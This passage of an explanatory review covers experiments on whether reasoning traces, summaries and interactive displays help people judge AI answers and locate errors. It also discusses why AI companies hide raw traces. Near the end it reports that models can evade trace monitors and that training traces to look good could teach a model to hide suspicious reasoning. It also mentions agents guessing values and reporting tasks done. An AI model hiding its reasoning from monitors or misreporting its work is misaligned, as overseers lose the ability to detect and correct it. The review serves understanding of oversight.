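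Palod and colleagues' best statistical evidence comes from a regression that allows for differences between participants and between problems. The odds of a correct judgement were 28 per cent lower when people saw only the answer than when they also saw the two-sided explanation (p = 0.032). However, this was one of only two significant results among 12 such comparisons of how well people judged answers. In the other, people appeared to accept more wrong answers with the one-sided argument than with the two-sided one (p = 0.017).

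The regression's 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio also seems too narrow. It runs from 0.53 to 0.97, where 1 would mean no difference. The counts alone give about 0.50 to 1.11, and allowing for repeated judgements by the same people would normally widen that range. The paper's own simpler comparison puts the change in accuracy between a loss of 2.6 points and a gain of 17.

Two-sided explanations may also have made a difference for reasons other than their arguments. They could be up to twice as long as one-sided ones, and they told readers explicitly that the answer might be wrong. A control group that saw a general warning could show whether the specific objections mattered.

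Showing people an alternative answer doesn't always help them judge the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people a model's two candidate answers on 122 questions where its confidence was low. This helped them when the AI was right, but didn't help significantly when it was wrong. If neither candidate is right, seeing both may even make people less likely to look for the right answer.

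### What readers already knew

Before seeing R1's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution to the problem, might be able to solve it with more time, or couldn't solve it. Palod and colleagues then calculated how often each group judged R1's answer correctly:

| What people saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
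| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

Among people shown summaries, accuracy was high for those who knew the problem and low for those who thought they might solve it. False trust was 21.4 per cent in the first group and 44.9 per cent in the second. Palod and colleagues conclude that summaries work very well for people who know the problem, but that people who are unsure are especially likely to accept a wrong answer when it comes with a summary.

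The answer-only results suggest more simply that familiar problems were easier to judge, and that summaries did little to change this. Participants who saw only the answer were right 80.0 per cent of the time when they knew the problem and 47.4 per cent when they thought they might solve it, a larger drop than with summaries. Among those who thought they might solve it, people with summaries did worse than those with the other kinds of explanation but slightly better than those with none.

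People who claimed to know the answer also had to write it down before they saw R1's. They could then compare the two answers and ignore the explanation, which is a good strategy if their own answer is right.

The groups were also small. The paper's table doesn't give their sizes, but they can be worked out from the percentages and totals. People who knew the problem made 24 judgements after seeing a summary, 19 of them correct, and 13 after seeing a two-sided explanation, eight of them correct. Two more correct judgements would have raised the score for two-sided explanations from 61.5 to 76.9 per cent. The middle groups were larger, with 83 judgements for summaries and 89 for two-sided explanations, but the 12-point difference between them is still within the margin of error.

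### Flawed reasoning behind a right answer

While Palod and colleagues varied the form of the explanation, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied its quality, its tone and how it appeared on screen in *Seeing the Reasoning*. In their online experiment, 68 people entered six factual questions and saw an AI's answer to each, with a step-by-step rationale. They then accepted or rejected each answer and rated their trust in it.

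One group saw the rationale together with the answer, another saw it after a short delay, and the third saw it only when they clicked a button. Everyone saw three sound rationales and three with a deliberate flaw. Some rationales also ended with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt about the reasoning.

| Version | Answers accepted | Trust in the information (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound rationale | 94% | 4.09 |
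| Flawed rationale | 86% | 3.81 |
| Expressed certainty | 96% | 4.14 |
| No such sentence | 91% | 3.97 |
| Expressed doubt | 84% | 3.75 |
| Shown at once | 89% | 3.92 |
| Shown after a delay | 95% | 3.91 |
| Shown on request | 88% | 4.03 |

The soundness of the rationale and the certainty the AI expressed had significant effects, but the way the rationale appeared didn't. Each of the three groups that saw it presented differently had only 22 or 23 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. People accepted 12 percentage points more answers when the AI included one sentence claiming certainty than when that sentence expressed doubt. This sentence added no information about the question and didn't have to match the quality of the reasoning.

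The eight-point drop in acceptance for flawed rationales suggests that people noticed bad reasoning, but it may have lowered their accuracy. In the paper's example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the AI correctly answers no in both versions. The flawed rationale places Miami in California, then notes that it is on the Atlantic and concludes that it isn't on the West Coast. Anyone who rejected the answer because of that mistake would have rejected a right answer. The same would be true of the other questions if they also paired flawed rationales with right answers.

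Participants similarly said in their comments that they used rationales to check the AI's logic, and some became wary when the reasoning didn't match an answer that seemed right. That caution is reasonable if they expect to use the AI again, because a program whose reasoning places Miami in California may well get the next question wrong.

Every participant could see a rationale, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been better off without one. Sun and colleagues write that flawed rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale did, but they had no group without rationales for comparison.

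### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) did include answers without explanations. Before the experiment, the researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up with that answer in nine. Suggesting follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources or a challenge to the answer, hardly helped, as people changed their final answer in only three of 47 attempts.

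In the main experiment, 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came either alone or with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both.

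The first two columns below come from the paper, and the other two follow from them:

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | False trust | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 51.4% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 48.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 49.0% | 51.5% |

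Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Kim and colleagues note that this matches an earlier, smaller fact-checking study by Si and colleagues. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. When people got both, the explanation cancelled most of the sources' effect on agreement with wrong answers.

Even when people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more than with right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues chose questions whose wrong answers sounded more plausible to most people, so it doesn't show that people generally prefer wrong answers.

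Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, those who did click answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but didn't use them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Although the sources were mostly accurate, people who clicked still answered incorrectly nearly two thirds of the time in these cases.

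People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans lived in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers that had a contradictory explanation and 83.3 per cent of those that had a consistent one (p = 0.002). Since only three questions involved contradictions, some of the difference may be due to the questions. But if contradictions do make readers more cautious, a summary that leaves them out removes a useful warning.

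Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta's answer was wrong, people wanted to ask one 65 per cent of the time if the answer came alone, but only 28 per cent of the time if it came with an explanation. This is a problem for systems that rely on dialogue to correct misunderstandings, because people may stop asking questions after a convincing first explanation.

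Later studies have extended these findings more than they have repeated them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) builds on Kim and colleagues' work by testing whether messages about language models change how people respond to correct and consistent explanations. It reports "nuanced effects".

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) is closer to a replication, although its task was different. Participants checked AI-generated answers using the full source document, passages a search tool had picked from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document and were about as accurate. They were also fast with the explanation, but relied on the AI too much and became less accurate, particularly when the answers were long. As in the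 experiment with Theta, evidence from outside the model was more useful than the model's own account.

### Why the results differ

The four main experiments asked people to do different things:

| Study | Task | What people could check | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | Solve a logic problem with a chatbot | The argument, using only the text of the problem | Total score |
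| Palod and colleagues | Accept or reject an answer to a hard exam problem | Very little | Right and wrong answers accepted |
| Sun and colleagues | Accept or reject an answer to a factual question | Familiar facts, such as where Miami is | Answers accepted |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer an obscure factual question | Three links to sources | Agreement and accuracy |

Some findings seem to contradict each other because the studies use different measures. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people rely too much on wrong answers, because agreement with those answers rose from 78.2 to 82.8 per cent. But false trust fell slightly, from 53.8 to 51.4 per cent, because agreement with right answers rose even more. The one-sided argument in Palod and colleagues' experiment had the same two effects. The two experiments' results are therefore more similar than their conclusions. In both,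 an explanation arguing that the answer was right increased acceptance of right answers by 11 to 14 points and of wrong answers by about four or five. Accuracy also rose slightly overall, which neither paper's conclusion mentions.

Such changes may not show up in a total score. If the summaries in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment had the same effect as these explanations, the gain on right answers minus the loss on wrong ones would have raised the average score by less than half a problem out of ten. That is more than the experiment found, but the tasks were different. People could work out the logic problems themselves, so they depended less on the AI's reasoning than someone who can't do calculus would on a calculus problem.

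People's ability to check an AI's answer probably matters more than the length of its reasoning. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with people recruited online on a task about tutoring decisions. Written reasoning from the AI made people more likely to follow its wrong suggestions. When participants saw only this reasoning, the tutors followed wrong suggestions 75 per cent of the time and the online recruits 80 per cent, but the difference wasn't significant. When the AI also highlighted the relevant passages, the tutors followed wrong suggestions 72 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the online recruits. Highlighting may have helped the tutors because it pointed them to evidence they knew how to interpret.

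Seeing a model's reasoning can help people a great deal in some settings. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, with and without step-by-step explanations from a language model. With the explanations, their accuracy rose by 29 per cent and their confidence by 25 per cent. But if most of the explanations were right, people could improve simply by following them, so a test that doesn't separate right explanations from wrong ones can't show whether people learned to tell them apart.

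As in the melanoma experiment, which presentation looks best can depend on how often the AI is right. In the experiments by Palod and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, half the answers were wrong, which makes mistakes easy to study but would be a terrible record for a real product. If *a* is the share of answers that are right, *r* the share of right answers people accept, and *w* the share of wrong answers they accept, then

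false trust = (1 − a) × w ÷ (a × r + (1 − a) × w)

If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates as in Palod and colleagues' experiment, false trust would be about 9 per cent with the answer alone and 7 per cent with either a full trace or a two-sided explanation. People would judge 72 per cent of answers correctly with the trace and 66 per cent with the two-sided explanation, because the trace group accepted more right answers. Someone who accepted every answer would be correct 90 per cent of the time. People would probably notice that the AI was usually right and accept more of its answers, but they might then miss more of its mistakes.

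## Which format helps a reader find a mistake?

A reader can know that an answer is wrong without knowing which step caused it. A diner who knows the meal is beef can reject a suggested white wine, but a developer checking a proof has to trace the mistake to a particular step, such as step 2. Experiments in which people accept or reject answers measure only whether they can recognize a wrong answer. To measure whether people can locate the mistake, researchers plant an error in a known step and ask them to point to it. *AgentStepper* (2026), a study of a debugger for coding agents, set separate tasks for understanding a run and for identifying the bug that made it fail.

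Two measures are useful here:

localisation rate = answers that name the faulty step ÷ answers that name any step, for traces with an error

false-alarm rate = answers that report a problem ÷ all answers, for traces without an error

False alarms matter because a developer who suspects a sound step may waste time on it, or "repair" a rule that was fine.

### Six formats compared

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 solve arithmetic problems, logic problems and factual questions in six formats:

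- **Direct answer:** the prompt doesn't ask for any reasoning.
- **Plain steps:** the prompt adds "let's think step by step".
- **Repeated attempts:** the model solves the problem five times and takes the most common answer.
- **Plan then solve:** the model writes a plan and then carries it out.
- **Subproblems:** the model splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order.
- **Template:** the model finds a general method for this type of problem and applies it.

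The researchers kept only the 27 problems, out of 140, that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format. They then inserted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 traces. Fifty people each checked one problem for errors in all six formats, shown in random order. Only some versions contained an error.

| Format | Noticed a problem | Named the right step | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
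|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Repeated attempts | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Plan then solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
| Subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

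People nearly always noticed that something was wrong in every format, but the formats differed much more in whether people could say where the error was. The localisation rate leaves out people who missed the error or answered "I cannot determine". When they are included, people found the faulty step in 21 of 24 traces with plain steps (87.5 per cent) and 12 of 24 with plan then solve (50 per cent).

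### One mistake in two formats

A made-up problem suggests how a plan might make an error harder to find. Tony sells 12 glasses of white wine at £7 and 8 glasses of red at £9. The wine cost him £85, so his profit is £71. Both solutions below contain the same false premise, that he sold 7 glasses of red.

| Step | Plain steps | Plan then solve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The white brings in 12 × £7 = £84. | Plan: add the income from 12 glasses of white and 7 of red, then subtract the cost. |
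| 2 | The red brings in 7 × £9 = £63. | The white brings in 12 × £7 = £84. |
| 3 | The total income is £84 + £63 = £147. | The red brings in 7 × £9 = £63. |
| 4 | The profit is £147 − £85 = £62. | The profit is £84 + £63 − £85 = £62. |

The wrong number of glasses appears only in step 2 of the plain steps, but in both step 1 and step 3 of the version with a plan. A reader who chooses step 3 has found the mistake but gets no credit, because the first faulty step is step 1.

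This would explain why 23 of 24 people noticed a problem in the plans but only 12 named the right step, though Lim and colleagues didn't test the idea. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with AI models that check reasoning. Either of two neighbouring steps could often be considered the first error, so the researchers repeated their analysis, this time also accepting answers that were one step off.

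### How strong is the evidence for plain steps?

If every answer were independent, the localisation gap between plain steps and plan then solve would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.004 in an exact test on the counts). But each of these formats had only six traces with errors, so about four people judged each trace. Two of the six plans with errors that happened to be hard to locate could account for most of the gap.

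Some evidence suggests that the errors weren't equally clear across formats. People who named a step also had to say what kind of error it contained. Among those who found the right step, 10 of 21 identified the error type correctly with plain steps, 11 of 19 with subproblems, and none of 12 with plan then solve. GPT-5 wrote a different solution for each format, so the planted errors may have differed too.

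The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. The study counted five for plan then solve and two for plain steps, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.42). It also counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm when the trace was correct, so some of these may have come from readers who were only unsure.

Differences in the mix of tasks complicate other comparisons. Lim and colleagues planted errors in the factual questions only for the subproblem and template formats, where they could change a fact without altering the passages supplied with the question. For the other four formats, factual questions therefore count towards the false-alarm rate but not the localisation rate. Plain steps and plan then solve had the same mix, so they can be compared fairly with each other, but comparing either with subproblems or templates partly compares different tasks.

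The setting probably made errors easier to notice than they would be in practice. Participants saw the same problem six times, so anyone who had already read a correct version could spot a number that had changed. Participants were all recruited from the principal investigator's courses, and a single model wrote every trace.

### Do people prefer the formats that work?

Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences don't match what helps them check an answer. Plan-then-solve was the most popular format overall, but it beat plain steps by only 13 votes to 11, and five people saw no difference between the formats.

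More specific questions produced more useful answers. Sixteen people said plain steps made it easiest to detect wrong steps, and six chose plan then solve. Thirteen said subproblems made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, while ten chose plain steps and only five chose plan then solve. Subproblems and plain steps also had the two highest localisation rates. Plan then solve got the most votes for showing how the steps relate to each other (15) and for confidence in deciding whether to trust the reasoning (16).

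People may like a plan because it gives them an overview, which is useful even if it doesn't help them find errors. A designer who asks users only which format is most helpful could easily pick the wrong one for debugging. Asking which format helps with a particular task seems to work better, but it doesn't replace testing.

### Adding colour, summaries and buttons

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) kept the solution the same and changed how it appeared on the screen. One problem is to find the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The solution converts the width to 5 feet and the length to 10 feet, then multiplies them to get 50 square feet.

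The study compared ordinary text with three interactive versions:

- The first kept the text but showed one step at a time.
- The second turned the steps into lines of simple code.
- The third drew a diagram in which arrows connect the number of tiles to the width, and the width to the area.

All three kept the problem in view beside the solution, summarised its main quantities and gave each quantity its own colour. Buttons let readers move backwards and forwards.

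The researchers analysed results from 125 people, mostly undergraduates. Each person used one version to check ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error.

| Version | Judged the solution correctly | Named the faulty step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
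| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Readers made significantly better judgements and were significantly better at locating mistakes with each of the three interactive versions than with ordinary text. The time they took didn't differ significantly between any two versions, and the quality of their judgements didn't differ significantly among the interactive ones.

The first column is a poor measure of judgement, because anyone who rejected all ten solutions without reading them would have scored 90 per cent, more than the average for any version. Each person saw only one correct solution, so the study can't show much about false alarms either. The localisation scores are more convincing, because readers had to find a particular step among four to seven.

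The statistics need checking, however, because the paper gives the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for judgement, localisation and time. Three different sets of data are very unlikely to produce identical results, so at least two are probably copying errors. The separate comparisons between versions differ. For localisation, the evidence is strong for the diagram (p < 0.001) but borderline for interactive text (p = 0.045).

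### Why do the two studies seem to disagree?

Plain text did best in one study and worst in the other:

| | Lim and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What differed between formats | The solution itself | The display of the same solution |
| Length of solutions | About 4 steps on average | 4 to 7 steps |
| Interactive controls | None | In every version except ordinary text |
| Problems each person checked for errors | 1, in six formats | 10, in one format |
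| Localisation with plain text | 95.5% | 66.1% |

Trace length probably isn't the reason, because the solutions were short in both studies. Plain text might start to cause trouble somewhere between four and seven steps, but neither study tested this. Neither study used the long, meandering traces of large reasoning models either. The plain text in these studies was a few tidy steps, so its success doesn't support showing people everything DeepSeek-R1 writes.

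Both studies asked people to name the faulty step, so the outcome measured doesn't explain the conflict either. Lim and colleagues' participants saw the same problem six times, which may have helped them do so well with plain steps. But they had that advantage with every format, so it can't explain why plain steps beat plans.

Interactivity fits the pattern better, since it was available only in the study where plain text did worse. But it came with colours, summaries and a problem statement that stayed visible, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test these separately. Readers of the code version did about as well as those with interactive text, even though the code version didn't reveal its solution one step at a time. This suggests that the features all three versions shared mattered more than the gradual reveal.

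The most likely explanation is that the two studies changed different things. When a model writes a plan before solving a problem, the reader has more text to check, and an error can appear in both the plan and the solution. Colour-coding adds no claims to check and makes it easier to see where each number came from. Both results could therefore be right. A direct test would show readers the same plain steps and plans with and without the interactive features.

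### Reasoning that readers can edit

Interactive displays can also let readers change the reasoning. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) built Hippo, which uses GPT-4o to divide a trace from DeepSeek-R1 into a tree of topics. Readers can add, edit or delete parts of the tree, and R1 then writes a new answer from the revised reasoning. Hippo also pauses where the reasoning depends on missing information about the user, such as a traveller's budget.

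Sixteen people used Hippo and an editable plain-text version to consider personal dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. On a seven-point scale, they rated Hippo higher for control (5.75 versus 4.19 for plain text), making sense of the reasoning (6.44 versus 5.19) and awareness of its assumptions (6.25 versus 4.69).

These results sometimes give reason to expect better error-finding, but the study didn't measure it. The dilemmas had no correct answers, so there was no agreed error to find. Seven people said Hippo made them more cautious about the final answer, seven said less cautious, and two said neither.

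Hippo's pauses may be its most useful feature for finding mistakes. Everyone responded to them, but people rarely edited the tree unprompted. With plain text, only four participants added their own experiences or opinions, and one said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." If the wine adviser paused to ask whether Tony's Specialty was still crab, a diner who had heard about the beef could correct the mistake without searching the proof. However, one participant said that too many questions made the model seem less capable.

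### Finding mistakes in an agent's run

An agent's mistake may be a single guess in a long series of sensible actions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a technology company to use a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one, and only three participants noticed.

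A second study, also with 12 people, compared three summaries of completed runs:

- A flowchart of the agent's actions led people to recognise 9 of 23 wrong answers.
- A written account with links to screenshots led them to recognise 12 of 23.
- A checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, with a list of the agent's assumptions, led them to recognise 15 of 23.

The checklist also took the longest, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent looked up every ticket price without showing that one of the prices was a guess.

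The researchers then linked the checklist to the full trace and tested it on 12 new people. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, compared with 35 of 48 using the agent's usual display. They recognised wrong answers about 40 seconds faster on average. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it (4.82 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.64).

The checklist's green ticks may have contributed. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported completing it. In the wine adviser, "Tony's Specialty is crab" would have a green tick beside it.

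Other displays draw attention to errors. *From Watching to Steering* presents a diagram of coding agents' runs that marks failed actions in red. People using the diagram answered 95 per cent of questions about the runs correctly and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76 per cent and 100 seconds for people using the coding tool's own log. The colour may have helped with questions about where an error was. But software can only mark failures it detects, and an agent that guesses a ticket price may not trigger an error message.

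ReasonDiag, the tool in *When the Chain Breaks*, marks errors in a model's reasoning by checking factual claims against web sources and using a logic program to test whether each step follows from earlier ones. A mathematics student used it on a 97-step calculation. She started at the answer and followed the red links back to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it.

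On 13 traces, ReasonDiag caught about 80 per cent of the faulty sentences, but only about 31 per cent of the sentences it flagged were faulty. Its designers accepted the false alarms because readers can dismiss them, whereas a missed error sends readers back to the full trace. Sixteen users rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but the study had no comparison group.

Readers may not go back to the full trace. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who said they spot-check their agents' work. Such readers could easily overlook the one-fifth of errors that ReasonDiag misses.

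## What do AI companies show their users, and why?

Readers can go back to a full trace only if the company that runs the model shows it to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google normally show a summary or nothing. Companies that publish their models' weights can't hide the trace from anyone who runs the model.

### How summaries became the norm

OpenAI released o1, its first large reasoning model, in September 2024. Chatbot users saw a summary of the trace. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* reports that developers building software on the model didn't even get the summary, although they paid for every token of the hidden trace.

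In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which displayed its whole trace. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released soon afterwards, also returned its full reasoning to developers. Google showed developers Gemini's raw thoughts in AI Studio, a website for trying out its models, and continued to do so even after removing the thoughts from the API, the interface other software uses to access a model.

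Both companies then switched to summaries. Anthropic did so with Claude 4 and told developers who needed the full text "in rare cases" to contact its sales team. Google replaced the raw thoughts in AI Studio with summaries at about the same time.

OpenAI let developers request a summary of a model's reasoning. Its staff explained in a forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, that only verified organisations could get one, and that o3 sometimes left it out, particularly when a request included tools. Agents depend on tools, so the developers with the longest runs to check were the most likely to get no summary.

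### What each company shows in late 2026

| Company | Chat users | Developers | Enterprise customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary | No readable trace, but a summary from models that support it | The same |
| Anthropic | Summary | Nothing by default on newer models, a summary on request | The same, with full Claude 4 traces by special arrangement as recently as May 2026 |
| Google | Summary | Summary | Summary |
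| DeepSeek and Moonshot | Up to the full trace, depending on the app | Full trace from models they run themselves | Full trace from models they run themselves |

OpenAI says in its guide to GPT-6.2 Astra and its other reasoning models that a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. It tells developers exactly how many tokens they are paying for but doesn't show them the text. If the model reaches its length limit while still reasoning, developers can pay for a trace without getting an answer.

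Some enterprise customers don't allow OpenAI to store their data. The API sends them an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which they hold on their own computers but can't read. Their software returns it with the next request so that the model can continue from it.

Anthropic also returns an encrypted copy. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, describes three settings for the readable part:

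- "Omitted", the default on newer models, returns no text.
- "Summarized" returns a summary, which a different model writes. The model that did the reasoning never sees it.
- "Updates" returns only short notes that some models write between tool calls for the person watching.

The notes are closer to a discourse-style explanation than to a filtered trace, because the model writes them for a reader. In one example, Claude is working on a login test that fails after an hour. It writes that the program never refreshes an expired token, and names the file it will edit next. Developers receive even these notes in condensed form. Claude also writes fewer of them during long chains of tool calls, where a reader might need them most.

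No setting returns Claude's raw trace, and developers can't edit the encrypted copy, so a tool like Hippo couldn't let people revise the trace.

Businesses that use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, AWS, have had similar restrictions. In January 2026, AWS's *Extended thinking* told customers to contact their account team for full Claude 4 traces. In May, Anthropic's *확장된 사고를 통한 구축*, a Korean edition of its guide, still listed the sales team as the contact for full traces. The newer guide rules out a public setting for raw traces but not private arrangements.

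The evidence on Google is older. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a developer using Gemini 3 Pro Preview reported that ordinary requests had stopped returning summaries, but requests that delivered the answer piece by piece still did. Google had evidently kept summaries for that generation of models.

DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, publish their models' weights. *What Is Reasoning* notes that open-weight models reveal their traces. An app built on one of these models may still hide the trace from its users, but the developer who runs the model can read it. The same is true of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks developers of one type of API to return the raw trace unless a request excludes it, and adds that OpenAI's hosted models won't offer this "for the time being".

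### Do the companies' reasons hold up?

Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes OpenAI's explanation for hiding o1's trace. OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace, and it didn't want users to see "an unaligned chain of thought". Anthropic's guide is briefer and refers to "preventing misuse".

Readability is a good reason to show most people a summary. Raw traces can be long and confusing, as the lay readers in Bhambri and colleagues' study found. Leaving out the summary as well can also save time, because Anthropic's servers can then begin sending the answer sooner. But a company that cared only about readability could put the full trace behind a button, as ReTrace did, and let developers decide whether to press it.

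Competition explains the missing button better. Willison takes "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train models on reasoning it had invested in. The worry is realistic, since Bhambri and colleagues found that raw traces are useful for training other models.

Other decisions fit this motive too. Several Claude models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, and the API labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction". OpenAI reveals the traces of a model it gives away but not those of the models it sells. Anthropic's sales-team route makes more sense if the danger depends on who reads the traces than if the aim is to spare customers a tedious text.

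Hiding the trace only partly protects a model from being copied. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* showed that outsiders can sometimes recover the trace, and competitors can still train on answers and summaries. Hiding the trace may make copying slower and more expensive, but it also keeps developers from using it to find bugs.

The argument about unsuitable content is stronger for some passages than for others. OpenAI wanted o1 to be able to reason about its rules without showing users steps that might break them. For example, a model deciding whether to answer a question about poisons might write part of the answer before refusing. That is a good reason to hide the passage from everyone, but not to hide harmless reasoning, such as a calculation of ticket prices.

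Anthropic's API already has a block that replaces passages removed for safety with encrypted text. If Anthropic used it for raw traces, only those passages would be hidden, and developers could read the rest. But hiding the whole trace is more cautious, because the filter would have to be reliable and even one missed passage could be dangerous.

A company may hide the full trace to keep it useful for monitoring. If customers could read the trace, the company would have a reason to train the model to write more politely and harmlessly. The model might then learn to leave suspicious thoughts out of the trace while still acting on them, and a monitor would miss them. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* presents this as one of OpenAI's two main motives, along with competition.

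A company could also publish the trace without training it to look good, though customers' complaints might make that policy harder to keep. Hiding the trace doesn't guarantee that monitoring will work, either. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra and related models could evade its trace monitors, mostly in tests where they were told to. Outsiders who see only summaries can't check whether a company has avoided training the trace to look good.

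### Developers say they can't debug from summaries

Suppose the wine adviser runs on a model with a hidden trace, and the summary reads, "I checked the menu and chose a wine to suit seafood." A developer can't tell from this whether the menu file was wrong or the model misread it.

Google heard many complaints of this kind in 2025. VentureBeat quotes a developer who wrote that, without the raw thoughts, "I can't accurately diagnose any issues". In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, another user mentioned editing the trace to steer Gemini towards better answers and studying it to learn. One person had cancelled a subscription.

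Google accepted much of the criticism. Replying in *Massive Regression*, it conceded that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug prompts and check Gemini's assumptions, and it promised to give developers early notice of future changes. Tech Issues Today quotes Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead for AI Studio, as writing that "the value is clear" and that some uses require raw thoughts.

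In *Massive Regression*, Google's representative could imagine raw thoughts becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models use more tools while they reason. This was a notable concession, since Google had just removed raw thoughts, but the representative did not promise to bring them back.

Users in another thread, *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude*, asked whom the summaries were for. One summary included the remark "I feel a bit overqualified", which a business is unlikely to want its customers to read. A developer reported that such remarks appeared only in the summaries, not in the raw thoughts. If so, summarizing, which can filter out unsuitable text, had introduced it here. The developers also found the summaries of little use for debugging.

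Goedecke, a developer who writes about AI, objects to how OpenAI promotes its newer API, though not to secret traces as such. OpenAI promotes the API as faster, more flexible and easier, but he thinks its real purpose is to work around the secrecy. A model loses its earlier reasoning if the developer can't send it back, so OpenAI needed an API that could carry the reasoning forward without revealing it.

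In February 2026, developers objected to an update to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The update replaced the names of files the agent was reading with lines such as "Read 3 files", which users could expand with a keyboard shortcut. The Register reported the reaction in *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*. Developers wanted the names for security checks and for reviewing a session afterwards. They also wanted to see at once if the agent was reading the wrong files, so they could stop it before it wasted tokens.

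Anthropic's lead for Claude Code defended the change, saying the simpler display let people focus on code changes and command output. Developers who wanted more detail could turn on a "verbose" mode. Anthropic then changed that mode to show the file paths but not the full thinking.

The developers had a stronger case here than in the disputes over reasoning text. A list of files records what the agent did, so it doesn't raise the same doubts about faithfulness as a model's account of its reasoning. It is also short and reveals little that a competitor could use for training. Anthropic could reply that users could still see the names by pressing a key, but even that extra step seemed to make a difference in Everett's experiment.

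### Who can still read the raw trace?

Companies that hide traces from their customers still use them internally. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists automated monitoring of agents' reasoning among the company's safeguards. OpenAI's researchers also work with evaluation data and the monitoring systems.

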